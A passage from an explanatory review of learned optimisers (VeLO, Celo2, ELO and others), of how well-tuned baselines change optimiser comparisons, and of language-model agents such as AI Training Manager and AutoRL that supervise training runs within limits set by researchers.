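| VeLO, full length | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, 75% length | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Both versions of the basic update rule scored 0 throughout. VeLO was clearly slower than Adam at reducing training loss, even though its meta-training had rewarded reducing that loss. VeLO's score of 0.00 understates its performance a little, because it reached two of the four training targets in about 1.5 times as many steps as Adam.

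VeLO had the best scores in the table on validation targets. Rezk and colleagues suggest that this is partly because some of the networks were overfitting, so an optimiser that reduces training loss less effectively can do better on new data. They may be right, but researchers usually care more about validation results, and Rezk and colleagues omit this advantage when they summarise that VeLO does not train faster.

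The speed test also put the full-length version at a disadvantage. The targets came from results at 75% of the time limit, and the Adam-type optimisers had schedules that ended at about that point. Full-length VeLO had not yet reached the sharp fall in loss that it usually produces at the end of a run. The 75% version removed most of this disadvantage but still trailed Adam badly on training targets.

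### Why the two evaluations differ

Rezk and colleagues give two main explanations. First, the original MLCommons comparison tested VeLO only against Adam, although different optimisers work best on different tasks. Second, most of the evidence for VeLO came from the 83 small tasks, which resemble its practice tasks. They did not repeat the test on those 83 tasks, so their results cast more doubt on VeLO's generality than on its speed on small networks.

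Two tasks appear in both evaluations, with nearly opposite results. On ResNet-50, VeLO matched the best Adam run on training loss in the original evaluation but generalised worse. In Rezk and colleagues' test, its training loss was more than twice Adam's, but its validation loss was the lowest. On the molecule task, VeLO was average among Adam's 20 settings in the original evaluation but had the lowest training loss of all in Rezk and colleagues' test. The choice of settings for the rival optimisers probably matters a lot, and the two teams also used different versions of the benchmark. A failure to generalise to new kinds of task cannot explain the difference, because the tasks are nominally the same.

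The ImageNet result also depends on how the other optimisers are tuned. VeLO reached 72.9% validation accuracy, ahead of 71.5% for NAdamW with default settings, but Rezk and colleagues also report a run with tuned settings that reached 77.4%. So a researcher able to do some tuning would have done better without VeLO on this task.

### Where VeLO stands now

Some comparisons between VeLO and newer learned optimisers use a different version of VeLO from the one Google released. In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) tested several learned optimisers on 17 tasks. They scored each by dividing tuned Adam's final loss by the optimiser's own and averaging the middle half of the results. Their new optimiser, Celo, scored 1.20, while "VeLO-S" scored 1.00, the same as Adam. VeLO-S is a smaller version of VeLO that they trained on four tasks, with the same small amount of computation as Celo.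 The result suggests that Celo's design learns more from limited meta-training, but it does not show that Celo beats Google's VeLO. *Celo2* reports that Celo and similar optimisers trained with little computation were still somewhat worse than VeLO.

*Celo2* tests the released version of VeLO. On language models with up to 1.3 billion weights, Moudgil and colleagues report that their new optimiser, Celo2, beat both AdamW and VeLO, and that VeLO failed to generalise to the larger models. On an image transformer trained for 50,000 steps, Celo2 needed about half as many steps to reach VeLO's final loss, although VeLO had been meta-trained on similar networks. On Atari games, VeLO stopped improving at a much lower score than AdamW or Celo2. Some of Celo2's advantage may come from tuning, since the team generally tried seven learning rates for it and for AdamW, while VeLO sets its step sizes automatically.

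Later optimisers have also outperformed VeLO on some smaller tasks. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reports that its optimiser reached a lower validation loss than VeLO on a small language model after the same training time.

Janson, Thérien and colleagues (2025) say in *PyLO* that few people use VeLO. They attribute this to the extra time it adds to each step and to Google having written it for JAX, a less widely used framework than PyTorch. Their PyTorch version includes faster code for the optimiser, which raised the training speed of one image transformer from about 50 to 191 images per second. They also found that adding a learning-rate schedule and weight decay to learned optimisers sometimes improves results substantially, but this brings back choices that VeLO was meant to remove.

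## Celo2 and ELO: learned optimisers from a few GPU-hours of meta-training

VeLO was meta-trained for 4,000 TPU-months but was still unreliable on models much larger than those in its meta-training tasks. Several groups have since meta-trained tiny optimisers on small networks within hours or days, relying on the optimiser's design to keep its updates a sensible size on large networks.

### Why the right update depends on the size of the network

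A unit in a hidden layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose every input is 1 and an update raises each weight by 0.001. The unit's output then changes by 0.128 if it has 128 inputs and by 8.192 if it has 8,192. Wider layers normally start with smaller weights, so the output has a typical size of about 1 at the start in both cases. The same update therefore slightly adjusts a narrow network but could wreck a wide one. Real inputs vary in size and sign, but the changes still tend to add up rather than cancel, because each weight's gradient is proportional to its input.

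Deeper networks and longer runs also cause problems. Errors in each layer carry into the next, and each bad update changes the starting point for all later ones. Some learned optimisers also take the step number as an input, so at step 25,000, one meta-trained only on 1,000-step runs receives a value outside the range it was trained on.

Many earlier designs let the small network decide the size of the update and then multiply its output by a fixed constant. Moudgil and colleagues note in *Celo* that this constant is set low, at 0.001, to keep meta-training stable. Such a design does not guarantee updates of a suitable size on a different network.

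One remedy is to divide each update by its root-mean-square (RMS), the square root of the average of its squared entries. For the update (0.3, −0.4), the squares are 0.09 and 0.16, their average is 0.125, and the RMS is 0.354. Dividing the update by its RMS gives (0.85, −1.13). The update (30, −40) gives the same result. With a learning rate of 0.0002, the two weights change by 0.00017 and 0.00023 in either case, so the learning rate alone sets the typical change per weight.

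This doesn't solve the width problem, however. If a typical change of 0.001 per weight is about right for a layer with 128 inputs, it is far too large for one with 8,192. The wider network needs a lower learning rate, set either by hand or by a formula.

### μLO: scaling updates by width

*µLO* (Thérien, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) adapts μP to learned optimisers. μP is the method that SOLAR's team used to carry a learning rate from narrow to wide networks. In each hidden layer, µLO divides the update by the number of inputs per unit. If the optimiser proposes a change of 0.128 for every weight, each weight changes by 0.001 in a layer with 128 inputs and by about 0.000016 in a layer with 8,192. If every input is 1, a unit's output changes by 0.128 in both layers. µLO also adjusts the starting weights and divides the output layer's results by its number of inputs.

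They meta-trained two optimisers this way, one with a simple per-weight network and one with VeLO's design. Meta-training used 1,000-step runs on image classifiers with widths of 128, 512 and 1,024, and took 100 GPU-hours for the simple design. For comparison, they meta-trained ordinary versions of both on the same tasks with the same amount of computation. On wider versions of these classifiers, the ordinary simple optimiser diverged beyond a width of 2,048, while the scaled one's loss kept improving.

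The team then ranked six optimisers by training loss on the widest version of each of five tasks, including a language model. After 5,000 steps, the scaled simple optimiser had an average rank of 1.6, the scaled VeLO design 2.0, Adam with μP 2.6 and AdamW 3.8. The two unscaled learned optimisers were last at 5.2 and 5.8. AdamW was at a disadvantage because its best learning rate changes with width, and the team tuned it only at a width of 1,024, although they tried more than 500 combinations of settings on each task. Adam with μP is a fairer comparison, and the scaled learned optimisers have a smaller lead over it. Average ranks don't show how large the differences in loss were.

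The theory behind μP covers only width, but Thérien and colleagues also report better transfer to networks five times as deep and runs 25 times as long as those in meta-training. When the image classifier had 16 layers instead of 3, the ordinary simple optimiser diverged immediately, while the scaled one trained it without trouble. In runs of 25,000 steps, the scaled optimisers steadily lowered the training loss on all three tasks. The best ordinary one made no progress on an image transformer, became unstable on a language model, and diverged after 8,000 steps on the classifier. The team suspects, but has not proved, that keeping the units' outputs at a stable size also helps with deeper networks and longer runs.

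### Celo2: learning the direction and leaving the step size to people

In *Celo2*, Moudgil and colleagues combine RMS division with a learning rate that people tune for each task. Their earlier optimiser, Celo, learned both its schedule and its update rule, and they blame the learned schedule for Celo's failure on large tasks.

For each weight, Celo2 receives the weight's value, its current gradient and three running averages of past gradients, which cover roughly the last 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. It also receives a running average of the squared gradient, and averages of squared gradients over the weight's row and column in its matrix. It divides each kind of input by its RMS, so the inputs have a similar scale on small and large networks. A network with two hidden layers of eight units then uses these inputs to compute a single number, the proposed change to the weight. Celo2 does not receive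 the step number, so a run longer than those in meta-training does not expose it to unfamiliar step numbers.

The practice tasks used four image-classification datasets (handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs and house numbers), with images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. Runs lasted between 100 and 2,000 steps. Meta-training used persistent evolution strategies with windows of 50 steps and made 100,000 updates to the optimiser, which took 4.5 hours on one GPU. VeLO's meta-training took well over half a million times as many chip-hours, although the chips differ and the 4.5 hours exclude the experiments that led to the final recipe.

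In those experiments, the team tested variants of a simpler version, Celo2-base, on a language model with 30 million weights. The validation loss was 3.812 with RMS division and 3.961 without it. Adding RMS division only after meta-training gave 3.992, so the optimiser has to be meta-trained with it. Randomly rescaling the practice networks' weights, as VeLO's team had done, mattered most. Without it, the loss rose to 4.417. Widening the optimiser's hidden layers from four units to eight lowered the loss from 4.128 to 3.812, but even wider layers did slightly worse.

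Celo2's meta-training used only images, but Moudgil and colleagues compared these design choices on a language model. Their choices therefore built some knowledge of language models into the optimiser, so the later tests on language models were not tests on a completely new kind of task.

In its largest test, Celo2 beat AdamW and VeLO at training a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times the size of the practice networks. The model trained on about 10 tokens per weight, half the usual recommendation, because computation was limited. The team took AdamW's candidate learning rates from earlier searches larger than Celo2's own.

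Celo2's best learning rate fell from 0.000464 for the 30-million-weight model to about 0.00002 for the largest one, a factor of 23. Network width rose only 5.3-fold, so dividing the learning rate by that increase would have given about 0.00009, more than four times the value the team used. Depth, batch size and run length also changed, which may explain the difference. Celo2's update rule transferred to the large model, but someone had to find a new learning rate for it.

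### How much of Celo2 is learned

The full version of Celo2 also uses a step from Muon, a hand-designed optimiser. AdamW scales each weight's change separately, while Muon treats a matrix of changes as a whole and makes all its directions about equally strong, an operation called orthogonalisation. For example, if the proposed change is a 2-by-2 matrix with 10 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, both diagonal entries become roughly 1. Muon applies orthogonalisation to a running average of gradients, and Celo2 applies it to the output of its small network. Both use Adam for some parts of the model, such as the table that represents each token.

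Muon is therefore the best baseline for measuring what the learned part contributes. Moudgil and colleagues made this comparison on a language model with 124 million weights, using a version of Celo2 that differed from Muon only in what it orthogonalised. Celo2 reached a final validation loss of 3.3559, and Muon reached 3.3564. Standard Celo2 finished at 3.3679, slightly worse than Muon. Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but by the end the learned network had almost no advantage over a simple running average.

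The team reports that Celo2 also takes 1.3 times as long to run as Adam, mostly because of orthogonalisation, so it needs at least 23% fewer steps to finish sooner. Celo2-base skips orthogonalisation and takes the same time as Adam.

### ELO: practising on the later part of a run

ELO, short for "efficient long-horizon learning", is a meta-training method that restarts some practice runs from saved states, to spend less time on early steps that the optimiser already handles well. Huang and colleagues save each practice run at its lowest loss, just before the loss rises or levels off. The next run starts from that saved state with probability 0.8, and otherwise from random weights, so an average of five runs build on one another before a fresh start. Each run lasts at most 2,000 steps, but in a test with a probability of 0.9, a series of linked runs reached step 91,221.

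An untrained optimiser soon ruins such long runs, and the resulting gradients are too noisy to learn from. ELO therefore starts by training the learned optimiser to imitate a hand-designed expert, such as AdamW or Muon. The expert makes all the updates at first, and the learned optimiser gradually takes over. DAgger can share control similarly in its early rounds. The score also shifts gradually from matching the expert to lowering the loss, so the learned optimiser can eventually outperform the expert.

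The imitation penalty treats direction and length separately:

penalty = 0.7 × (1 − cosine of the angle between the updates) + 0.3 × difference in length

Suppose the expert's update is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the learned optimiser proposes (4, 3), the length is right and the cosine is 0.96, so the penalty is 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.028. If it proposes (6, 8), the direction is right but the update is 5 units too long, so the penalty is 1.5. Penalising errors in direction and length separately gave better results than penalising the squared difference between the two updates.

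Using the saved states without an expert made meta-training unstable. Using an expert alone helped a lot, and combining the two worked best. Muon was the best expert for Celo2, probably because both orthogonalise their updates. AdamW was a better expert for a simple per-weight optimiser that does not orthogonalise its updates.

Meta-training Celo2 with ELO took 6 hours 25 minutes on one H100 GPU, compared with 5 hours 11 minutes for ordinary Celo2 on the same hardware. The table shows validation accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, averaged over three runs.

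| Optimiser | ResNet-50 | Image transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Simple per-weight optimiser | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| The same, trained with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2, trained with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

ELO improved the simple optimiser greatly and Celo2 slightly. The learned optimisers needed stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) than AdamW, and the team chose the augmentation strength separately for each method.

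On language models with 30 and 124 million weights, Celo2 trained with ELO had the lowest validation loss of all the optimisers tested, including its teacher, Muon. On the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, it still beat AdamW and ordinary Celo2, but Muon had the lowest loss. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisers transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones, and suggest adding scaling rules such as μP.

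The win at 124 million weights calls for some caution because the same model was used to choose the resume probability. A value of 0.1 gave the best results on a small image task, but the team chose 0.8 because it gave a lower validation loss on the 124-million-weight language model. The 1.3-billion-weight model was not used to make that choice.

### Recombining old gradients

*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (October 2026) describes an optimiser that makes fewer decisions. It divides the weights into groups of up to 256. For each group, it stores the latest gradient and five averages of earlier gradients, taken over separate periods of up to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. A network with 37,389 parameters sets each stored value's share of the update, with shares adding up to 1, and an overall scale between 0 and 2.

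Suppose the latest gradient for one weight is 0.2 and the average of the two before it is −0.1. If their shares are 0.25 and 0.75 and the scale is 0.8, the combined gradient is 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.075) = −0.02. The weight rises by 0.02 because the older gradients outweigh the newest one.

Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours on four classifiers with at most 8,450 weights each, in runs of 160 steps. On 12 new tasks, the learned optimiser averaged 5.3% better than Adam at its default learning rate. When tuned for each task, Adam was 2.9% better than that default, and the basic update rule with momentum was 3.7% better. None of these hand-designed baselines used a learning-rate schedule, which would probably have helped them.

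The optimiser did well on BERT-Tiny, a small model that fills in missing words. But on a small GPT model it finished at a loss of 4.280, behind tuned Adam at 4.270 and VeLO at 4.229. On an image transformer it reached 31.2% accuracy, compared with 33.5% for tuned AdamW and 35.2% for VeLO.

The only result on a larger model is a tie with Adam on BERT-Base (110 million weights). Both runs ended at a loss of 7.41, although the far smaller BERT-Tiny had reached about 3.5 on the same data after the same number of updates. Both runs evidently failed to train the model properly, so the tie is not evidence of how well the optimiser scales.

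In the same tests, Celo2 came out 6% below default Adam. But Celo2 is designed to have its learning rate tuned for each task, and the team did not do this. They used a constant 0.001 for the image transformer, while Moudgil and colleagues had found that 0.000046 worked best on a larger one. The result mainly shows how badly Celo2 can do with an unsuitable learning rate.

### What people still choose

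These systems leave different amounts of tuning to the user. The table lists what the researchers chose or searched for when testing each one.

| Optimiser | Peak learning rate | Schedule | Weight decay | Other choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μLO | None | None | None | Starting weights and layer scaling that follow μP |
| Celo2 | Seven values tried | Warmup, then cosine decay on most tasks | Three values tried on language models | Which weights to leave to Adam |
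| Celo2 with ELO | Seven values tried | Cosine | Four values tried | Strength of data augmentation for images |
| Gradient-history optimiser | None, except for the parts left to Adam | None | None | Grouping of weights and length of history |

Celo2 has about as many settings as AdamW, so it saves no tuning. Its benefit has to come from a better model or a shorter run. μLO requires much less tuning, but the μLO paper tests it mostly on short runs and measures training loss.

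### How much tuning the baseline changes the result

Claims that a new optimiser beats AdamW depend heavily on how well AdamW was tuned. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) compared 11 hand-designed optimisers on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. For the smaller models, they changed one setting at a time until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. The gap between Celo2 and Muon is 0.0005, a sixth of that threshold.

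Wen and colleagues measured an optimiser's speed by how much data it needed to reach a given loss. If Muon needs 10 billion tokens and AdamW needs 13 billion, Muon's speed-up is 1.3. Many papers had claimed speed-ups of 2 over AdamW. Wen and colleagues got a speed-up of up to 2 just by raising AdamW's learning rate in a widely copied recipe for a model with about 100 million weights. No optimiser achieved a speed-up above 1.4 over well-tuned AdamW. The speed-up from Muon and similar methods shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion weights. An extrapolation from 16 runs predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

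By this standard, the AdamW baseline in Celo2's largest test looks weak. Its learning rate was 0.0002, while Wen and colleagues generally found the best rates between 0.004 and 0.008 for models with 520 million weights. Larger models need lower rates and the two set-ups differ, but a gap of 20 to 40 times is hard to explain by those differences. ELO's comparison is better evidence, because Huang and colleagues searched learning rates up to 0.01 for AdamW, and AdamW still lost to Celo2 trained with ELO.

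Even that search was coarse, with seven learning rates each about 3.2 times the one before. The best rate could be almost 1.8 times higher or lower than the nearest one tried. Wen and colleagues found that doubling one optimiser's learning rate erased its lead over a rival. A finer search could therefore change small differences in the ELO results, including Muon's lead at 1.3 billion weights.

Run length and batch size also affect how optimisers compare. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models with 11 optimisers. Many beat AdamW in short runs, but AdamW often caught up in longer ones. On a model with 720 million weights, the optimiser SOAP beat AdamW at the usual run length but fell behind it in a longer run. Celo2's largest test was only half the usual length, so it does not show whether its advantage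 over AdamW would last.

The two benchmarks also differ on which optimisers are best. Semenov and colleagues found that AdEMAMix and MARS, two relatives of AdamW, were clearly ahead at 720 million weights, while Wen and colleagues found that Muon and other methods that treat matrices as a whole did better. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to batch size, since averaging more old gradients helps most when batches are small and noisy. They also tuned learning rates more thoroughly on their larger models.

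Beating AdamW is weak evidence that the learned parts of Celo2 and ELO are useful, because orthogonalisation alone gave Muon a speed-up of 1.1 to 1.4 times over AdamW. Celo2 gets that benefit without any meta-training. A lead over equally well-tuned Muon would be better evidence, but so far such leads have appeared only on models with 124 million weights or fewer.

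## Language models that supervise a run in progress

A general language model can supervise a training run without the meta-training that VeLO and Celo2 needed. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues tried this with Interactive Training, software that lets a person or a program change settings during a run.

### A person and a language model at the same controls

In one experiment, an expert fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text, watching the losses on a dashboard and changing the learning rate by hand. The expert lowered the rate when the training loss began to oscillate, and reached a lower validation loss than a comparison run in which the rate fell linearly from 0.00001 to zero.

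This experiment is useful because few others test a person adjusting a run as it happens, but it is very small. Zhang and colleagues show the results only as curves, apparently for one run of each kind. They do not report any search for a good starting learning rate, so a better-tuned schedule might have matched the expert.

When o4-mini rescued a run with a far too high learning rate, it had less freedom than the expert, since it could only double, halve or keep the rate at each step. Nine halvings reduce 0.005 to about 0.00001, so a program that always answered "Half" would have fixed the problem in nine steps, but it would then have kept halving the rate until training stopped. The skill is in knowing when to stop halving, and the curves from one rescue are weak evidence that o4-mini can do this.

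### A journal of requests and results

The original software had a fixed list of commands and worked with only one training library. *Interactive Training 2* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaced this with a general scheme in which the researcher registers each setting that may change, with its type, allowed range and a written description. People, scripts and language models send requests to the same queue, and the training program carries them out between steps, at points the researcher has chosen.

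The software records each request in a journal, along with its sender, its content, when it arrived and whether it succeeded. The journal also holds measurements, evaluations and checkpoints. In one run, GPT-5.5 requested a checkpoint at 6:01:46, and two seconds later the journal recorded a saved checkpoint at step 200 with a loss of 0.2709. A model that learns to imitate such decisions needs a record like this, which keeps the situation, the decision and the result together.

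The team released journals from five projects, covering 47 rounds of training supervised by GPT-5.5. The journals contain 1,207 successful actions, and the language model cost $36.54 in total. They would make an awkward training set because the demonstrator is a language model rather than a person, and the files leave out the step-by-step measurements. The journals also summarise the successful actions in each round, so a model trained to imitate them would learn little about when to leave a run alone.

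The best scores improved in all five projects. In one, GPT-5.5 wrote after a round that it had not yet tried changing Muon's momentum. It lowered the momentum from 0.95 to 0.90 in the next round, and the validation loss fell from 4.459 to 4.429. But the comparison in each project is between a single round without the language model and the best of seven or ten rounds with it, so some improvement would come from the extra attempts alone. Zhang and colleagues do not present the scores as a controlled comparison. Much of the tuning also happened between rounds, since each round started with a new network and a new plan.

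### AI Training Manager: from measurements to a limited change

*Interactive Training 2* pauses training while the supervising language model composes its answer. Rao and Advani (2026), in *AI Training Manager*, let training continue. When they trained a small language model, their software sent the supervising model a request 100 steps before each scheduled evaluation and discarded any answer that took more than 500 steps to arrive.

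Each request describes the task, gives general advice on interpreting training, and lists the settings the manager may change. It also covers the run so far, including the current settings, recent losses and evaluations, saved checkpoints, and the manager's earlier decisions with the measurements that followed them.

GPT-5.4 reads all this and decides whether to intervene. If it does, it specifies the change, predicts its effect, and lists the measurements to check later. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, then converts the decision into a fixed format. It receives no measurements and has instructions not to reconsider the diagnosis.

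An ordinary program then checks the request against limits that Rao and Advani set before the run. Each setting has an allowed range and a maximum change per decision. For example, if the learning rate can range from 0.00001 to 0.001 but change by at most a factor of two per decision, the program would reject a cut from 0.001 to 0.0001, even though both values are in range. The manager would need four decisions to make that cut, and at one decision every 500 steps, the last would come 1,500 steps after the first. If a request is invalid, the manager gets one retry, and a second invalid request counts as no change. *Interactive Training 2* instead moves an out-of-range number to the nearest allowed value.

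The manager cannot change the network's design, the training code or the definition of success, and it cannot change the weights directly. In the robot experiment, it could change how heavily a collision counted in the training reward, but the evaluation always counted a collision as a failure, so the manager couldn't improve its results by redefining the goal.

These limits reduce the harm from one bad decision, but a series of small steps in the wrong direction can still take a setting to the end of its range. The limits also slow down good decisions and rule some out, such as the change to the network that finally stabilised Marin's run.

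The run continues while GPT-5.4 is working, so the software checks that a change is still allowed before applying it. It attaches the later measurements to the decision and includes both in future requests. In the robot experiment, the manager could also order a rollback, which restored the weights and the optimiser's state but kept the current settings. Otherwise the run might have returned to the settings that caused the trouble.

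### The overfitting test

Rao and Advani tested the manager on failures they created deliberately. They trained a small language model on short stories for 10,000 steps and also trained it to predict whether a story contained dialogue. With 20,000 stories and a fixed schedule, the final validation loss averaged 0.663 over three runs. With only 2,000 stories, the model memorised them. Its training loss fell to 0.118, while its validation loss improved at first and then rose to 1.971.

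With the manager supervising the runs on 2,000 stories, the final validation loss was 0.900, which closes about 82% of the gap to the runs with ten times as many stories. The manager raised dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and makes memorising harder, from 0 to as much as 0.20. It also raised weight decay and gave less weight to the dialogue task, which the model being trained had already learned. Of the manager's answers to 57 requests, 9 changed the settings, 46 left them unchanged, and 2 were invalid.

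The manager recognised the problem, but falling training loss with rising validation loss is the textbook sign of overfitting. The usual remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the best validation loss. Rao and Advani acknowledge that it could have helped here but did not include it in the comparison. The figure of 1.971 therefore comes from a model that a researcher would probably have discarded for an earlier checkpoint. A run with dropout fixed at 0.20 from the start would also have been a useful comparison.

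### Opposite faults in a simulated robot

Rao and Advani then used the manager on a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. They created two sets of bad settings. The aggressive set made large updates, encouraged a lot of random exploration and barely penalised collisions. The conservative set did the opposite. The manager had the same instructions and controls in both cases.

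The table gives some of the settings and the share of test episodes in which the arm reached the target safely. The entropy coefficient controls how strongly training rewards random variation in the arm's movements. Ranges show the values observed after the manager's interventions.

| | Healthy settings | Aggressive | Aggressive with manager | Conservative | Conservative with manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
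| Learning rate of the policy | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.0002 to 0.0009 | 0.00003 | 0.0002 to 0.0009 |
| Entropy coefficient | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.0003 to 0.001 |
| Collision penalty | 5 | 1 | 10 | 25 | 25 to 35 |
| Bonus for safe success | 5 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 3 to 5 |
| Safe success | 0.695 | 0.121 | 0.764 | 0.413 | 0.705 |

In both cases, the managed runs did about as well as those with healthy settings, or slightly better. The manager raised the learning rate in one case and lowered it in the other, ending in nearly the same range, so it was responding to the run rather than applying a fixed remedy.

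It is less clear whether the manager correctly diagnosed each fault. Too little exploration was part of the conservative fault, but the manager never raised the entropy coefficient above its starting value, and sometimes lowered it. The runs recovered anyway. Changes to the learning rate may explain most of the recovery, in which case a simple rule for that one setting might have been enough. Rao and Advani did not test the changes separately.

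In the robot runs, later measurements fully supported 64 of the 86 expectations the manager wrote down. This result is also less impressive than it sounds, because half of each test was whether performance then improved as expected, and in a recovering run it often will, whatever the manager changes. Rao and Advani avoid calling the figure prediction accuracy.

In one aggressive run, the manager could not see its earlier decisions or their effects. It intervened at all 24 opportunities, compared with an average of 14 in the ordinary runs, and kept lowering the entropy coefficient and raising the collision penalty before earlier changes had time to work. Safe success was 0.656, below the ordinary average of 0.764 but far above the 0.121 without a manager. One run cannot establish the size of the effect. The behaviour makes sense, though, because a manager needs to know what has been tried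 and what happened, just as an imitator of the K2-Horizon engineers would need to know about failed restarts.

These experiments, which used three runs per condition and faults that the researchers chose, show that a language model can correct some obvious mistakes within fixed limits. Rao and Advani did not compare it with a purpose-built controller or one trained by reinforcement learning, so the results do not show that it is the best tool. They write that a purpose-built controller is simpler, cheaper and probably more reliable when the fault and its remedy are known in advance. They expect a language model to be most useful in long runs with many interacting signals, but they have not tested it in such runs.

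### AutoRL: separate agents for watching, proposing and deciding

AutoRL, a system from the Chinese company Meituan and several universities, covers more of a researcher's job. It supervises reinforcement learning of language models, in which a grading program provides the rewards. Eight language-model agents share the supervision.

Four agents watch the run. One follows losses and gradients, one reads the model's answers and rewards, one tracks evaluation scores, and one looks for crashes and delays. If any of them reports a problem or a plateau, three others diagnose it independently. One of these specialises in adjusting existing settings, one in new methods, and one in finding errors in the code and the arguments. They criticise each other's proposals for up to five rounds, test what they can without using the training hardware, and vote. An eighth agent, the orchestrator, makes the final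 decision. Early in one run, it rejected a unanimous recommendation because the scores were still improving.

The orchestrator can apply some changes while training continues. Others, such as edits to the training code, require stopping the run and restarting it from a checkpoint. The researchers decide in advance what the agents may change, and the evaluation method stays fixed. In the main experiments, the agents could not change the learning rate or batch size, so the results don't show how well they would tune those settings.

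The team trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on mathematics problems. They compared AutoRL against fixed settings and against Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. Both AutoRL and Codex used GPT-6.1 Sol. The table shows scores in per cent, and the last column marks tests whose problems also appeared in the evaluations during training.

| Test | Fixed settings | Codex | AutoRL | Used during training |
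|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 46.7 | 50.0 | 66.7 | Yes |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 45.0 | 43.3 | 56.7 | Yes |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 20.0 | 26.7 | 31.7 | Yes |
| Beyond AIME (mathematics) | 26.0 | 25.0 | 32.5 | Yes |
| IMO-AnswerBench (mathematics) | 27.0 | 16.1 | 36.8 | No |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 57.9 | 37.7 | 59.7 | No |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 44.7 | 45.3 | 47.2 | No |
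| MBPP (coding) | 63.6 | 31.8 | 65.3 | No |
| LiveCodeBench, hard problems | 5.7 | 4.5 | 6.8 | No |

AutoRL had the highest score on every test. The first four gains probably overstate its advantage, because the agents received total scores on those problems throughout the run and could keep whatever changes raised them. IMO-AnswerBench, another mathematics test, is better evidence because it was not part of that feedback, and AutoRL still gained almost 10 points over fixed settings. Each method appears to have been run only once. Results were mixed on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, where AutoRL tied with fixed settings on HMMT and came slightly behind Codex on two other mathematics tests.

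The Codex column shows that most of Qwen3-4B's mathematics scores rose after training under Codex, but its scores on MMLU-Pro and MBPP fell far below their pre-training-run levels of 55.9% and 62.6%. The evaluations during the run covered only mathematics, so they could not have revealed these declines.

### What AutoRL changed

AutoRL made no changes to the Qwen3-4B run for the first 100 steps. It then corrected how the training grader matched multiple-choice answers, added a small reward for varied output and later increased it, and penalised wrong answers that repeated in a loop. On the 190 problems used for monitoring, accuracy peaked at 41.6%, compared with 31.3% for fixed settings. The peak slightly overstates AutoRL's accuracy, because each evaluation marked only 380 answers and could vary by a few points by chance. At step 190, the last that both runs reached, AutoRL scored 37.9%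 and the run with fixed settings scored 30.3%.

The agents made 131 proposals in this run and adopted 20. Ten of these corrected the grader or the training data, nine adjusted numerical settings, and one extended the reward. The agents also proposed three new learning rules but adopted none. The ten corrections made the reward better match the researchers' goal of correct answers, rather than improving how training optimized the existing reward, so a controller of learning rate or batch size could not have made them.

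The choice of language model mattered as much as the division of roles. When the team replaced GPT-6.1 Sol with GLM-5.2, AutoRL's peak on the monitoring problems fell to 32.9%, just above Codex's 32.1%. Codex used a stronger model than GLM-5.2, so the division of roles may still have helped AutoRL. Codex also restarted training for every change and spent 122 of its 273 steps repeating earlier parts of the run, while AutoRL with GPT-6.1 Sol repeated none.

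In another experiment, the researchers began training a larger model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, with a crude grader and no penalty for drifting from the original model. AutoRL repaired the grader four times and added the missing penalty. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 73.2%, while accuracy in a run that kept the original flaws fell to 56.1%. The researchers chose these flaws themselves, as Rao and Advani did in their tests.

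AutoRL also supervised a 14.7-day run that trained LongCat-Flash-Lite to write software on 224 processors. The share of tasks solved on the first attempt rose from 52.3% to a peak of 65.1% and ended at 63.2%. There was no comparison run, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from the supervision. The run failed 11 times. Seven recoveries were simple restarts from a checkpoint, which an ordinary script could do. The agents did more in the other four, for example lowering the learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.000002 after repeated numerical errors. The agents caused one of these four failures themselves, with a change to numerical precision that was incompatible with other code. They withdrew that change and kept the rest of the repair.

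### Can language models tell where a run is heading?

A supervisor should intervene only if the run would otherwise turn out worse, so it needs some idea of how the run will go if left alone. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* tested this kind of forecasting on 682 real training runs. Each forecaster received the first 20% of a run's curve and predicted eight later points, from 30% of the way through the run to its end. The language models also received the run's settings, a description of the experiment and parts of its code.

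Losses and rewards have different scales, so the team compared each forecast with the simplest alternative, which is to repeat the last value observed:

skill = 1 − geometric mean of (forecast error / error from repeating the last value)

A perfect forecast scores 1, repeating the last value scores 0, and anything worse is negative. Suppose the forecast errors on two runs are 0.05 and 0.30, and repeating the last value gives an error of 0.20 on both. The ratios are 0.25 and 1.5, their geometric mean is √(0.25 × 1.5) = 0.61, and the skill is 0.39. The total error has fallen by only 12.5%, from 0.40 to 0.35, so a skill of 0.39 does not mean that 39% of the error has gone. (The full score also gives equal weight to each group of runs.)

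| Forecaster | Loss curves | Reward curves | Runs shared by individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
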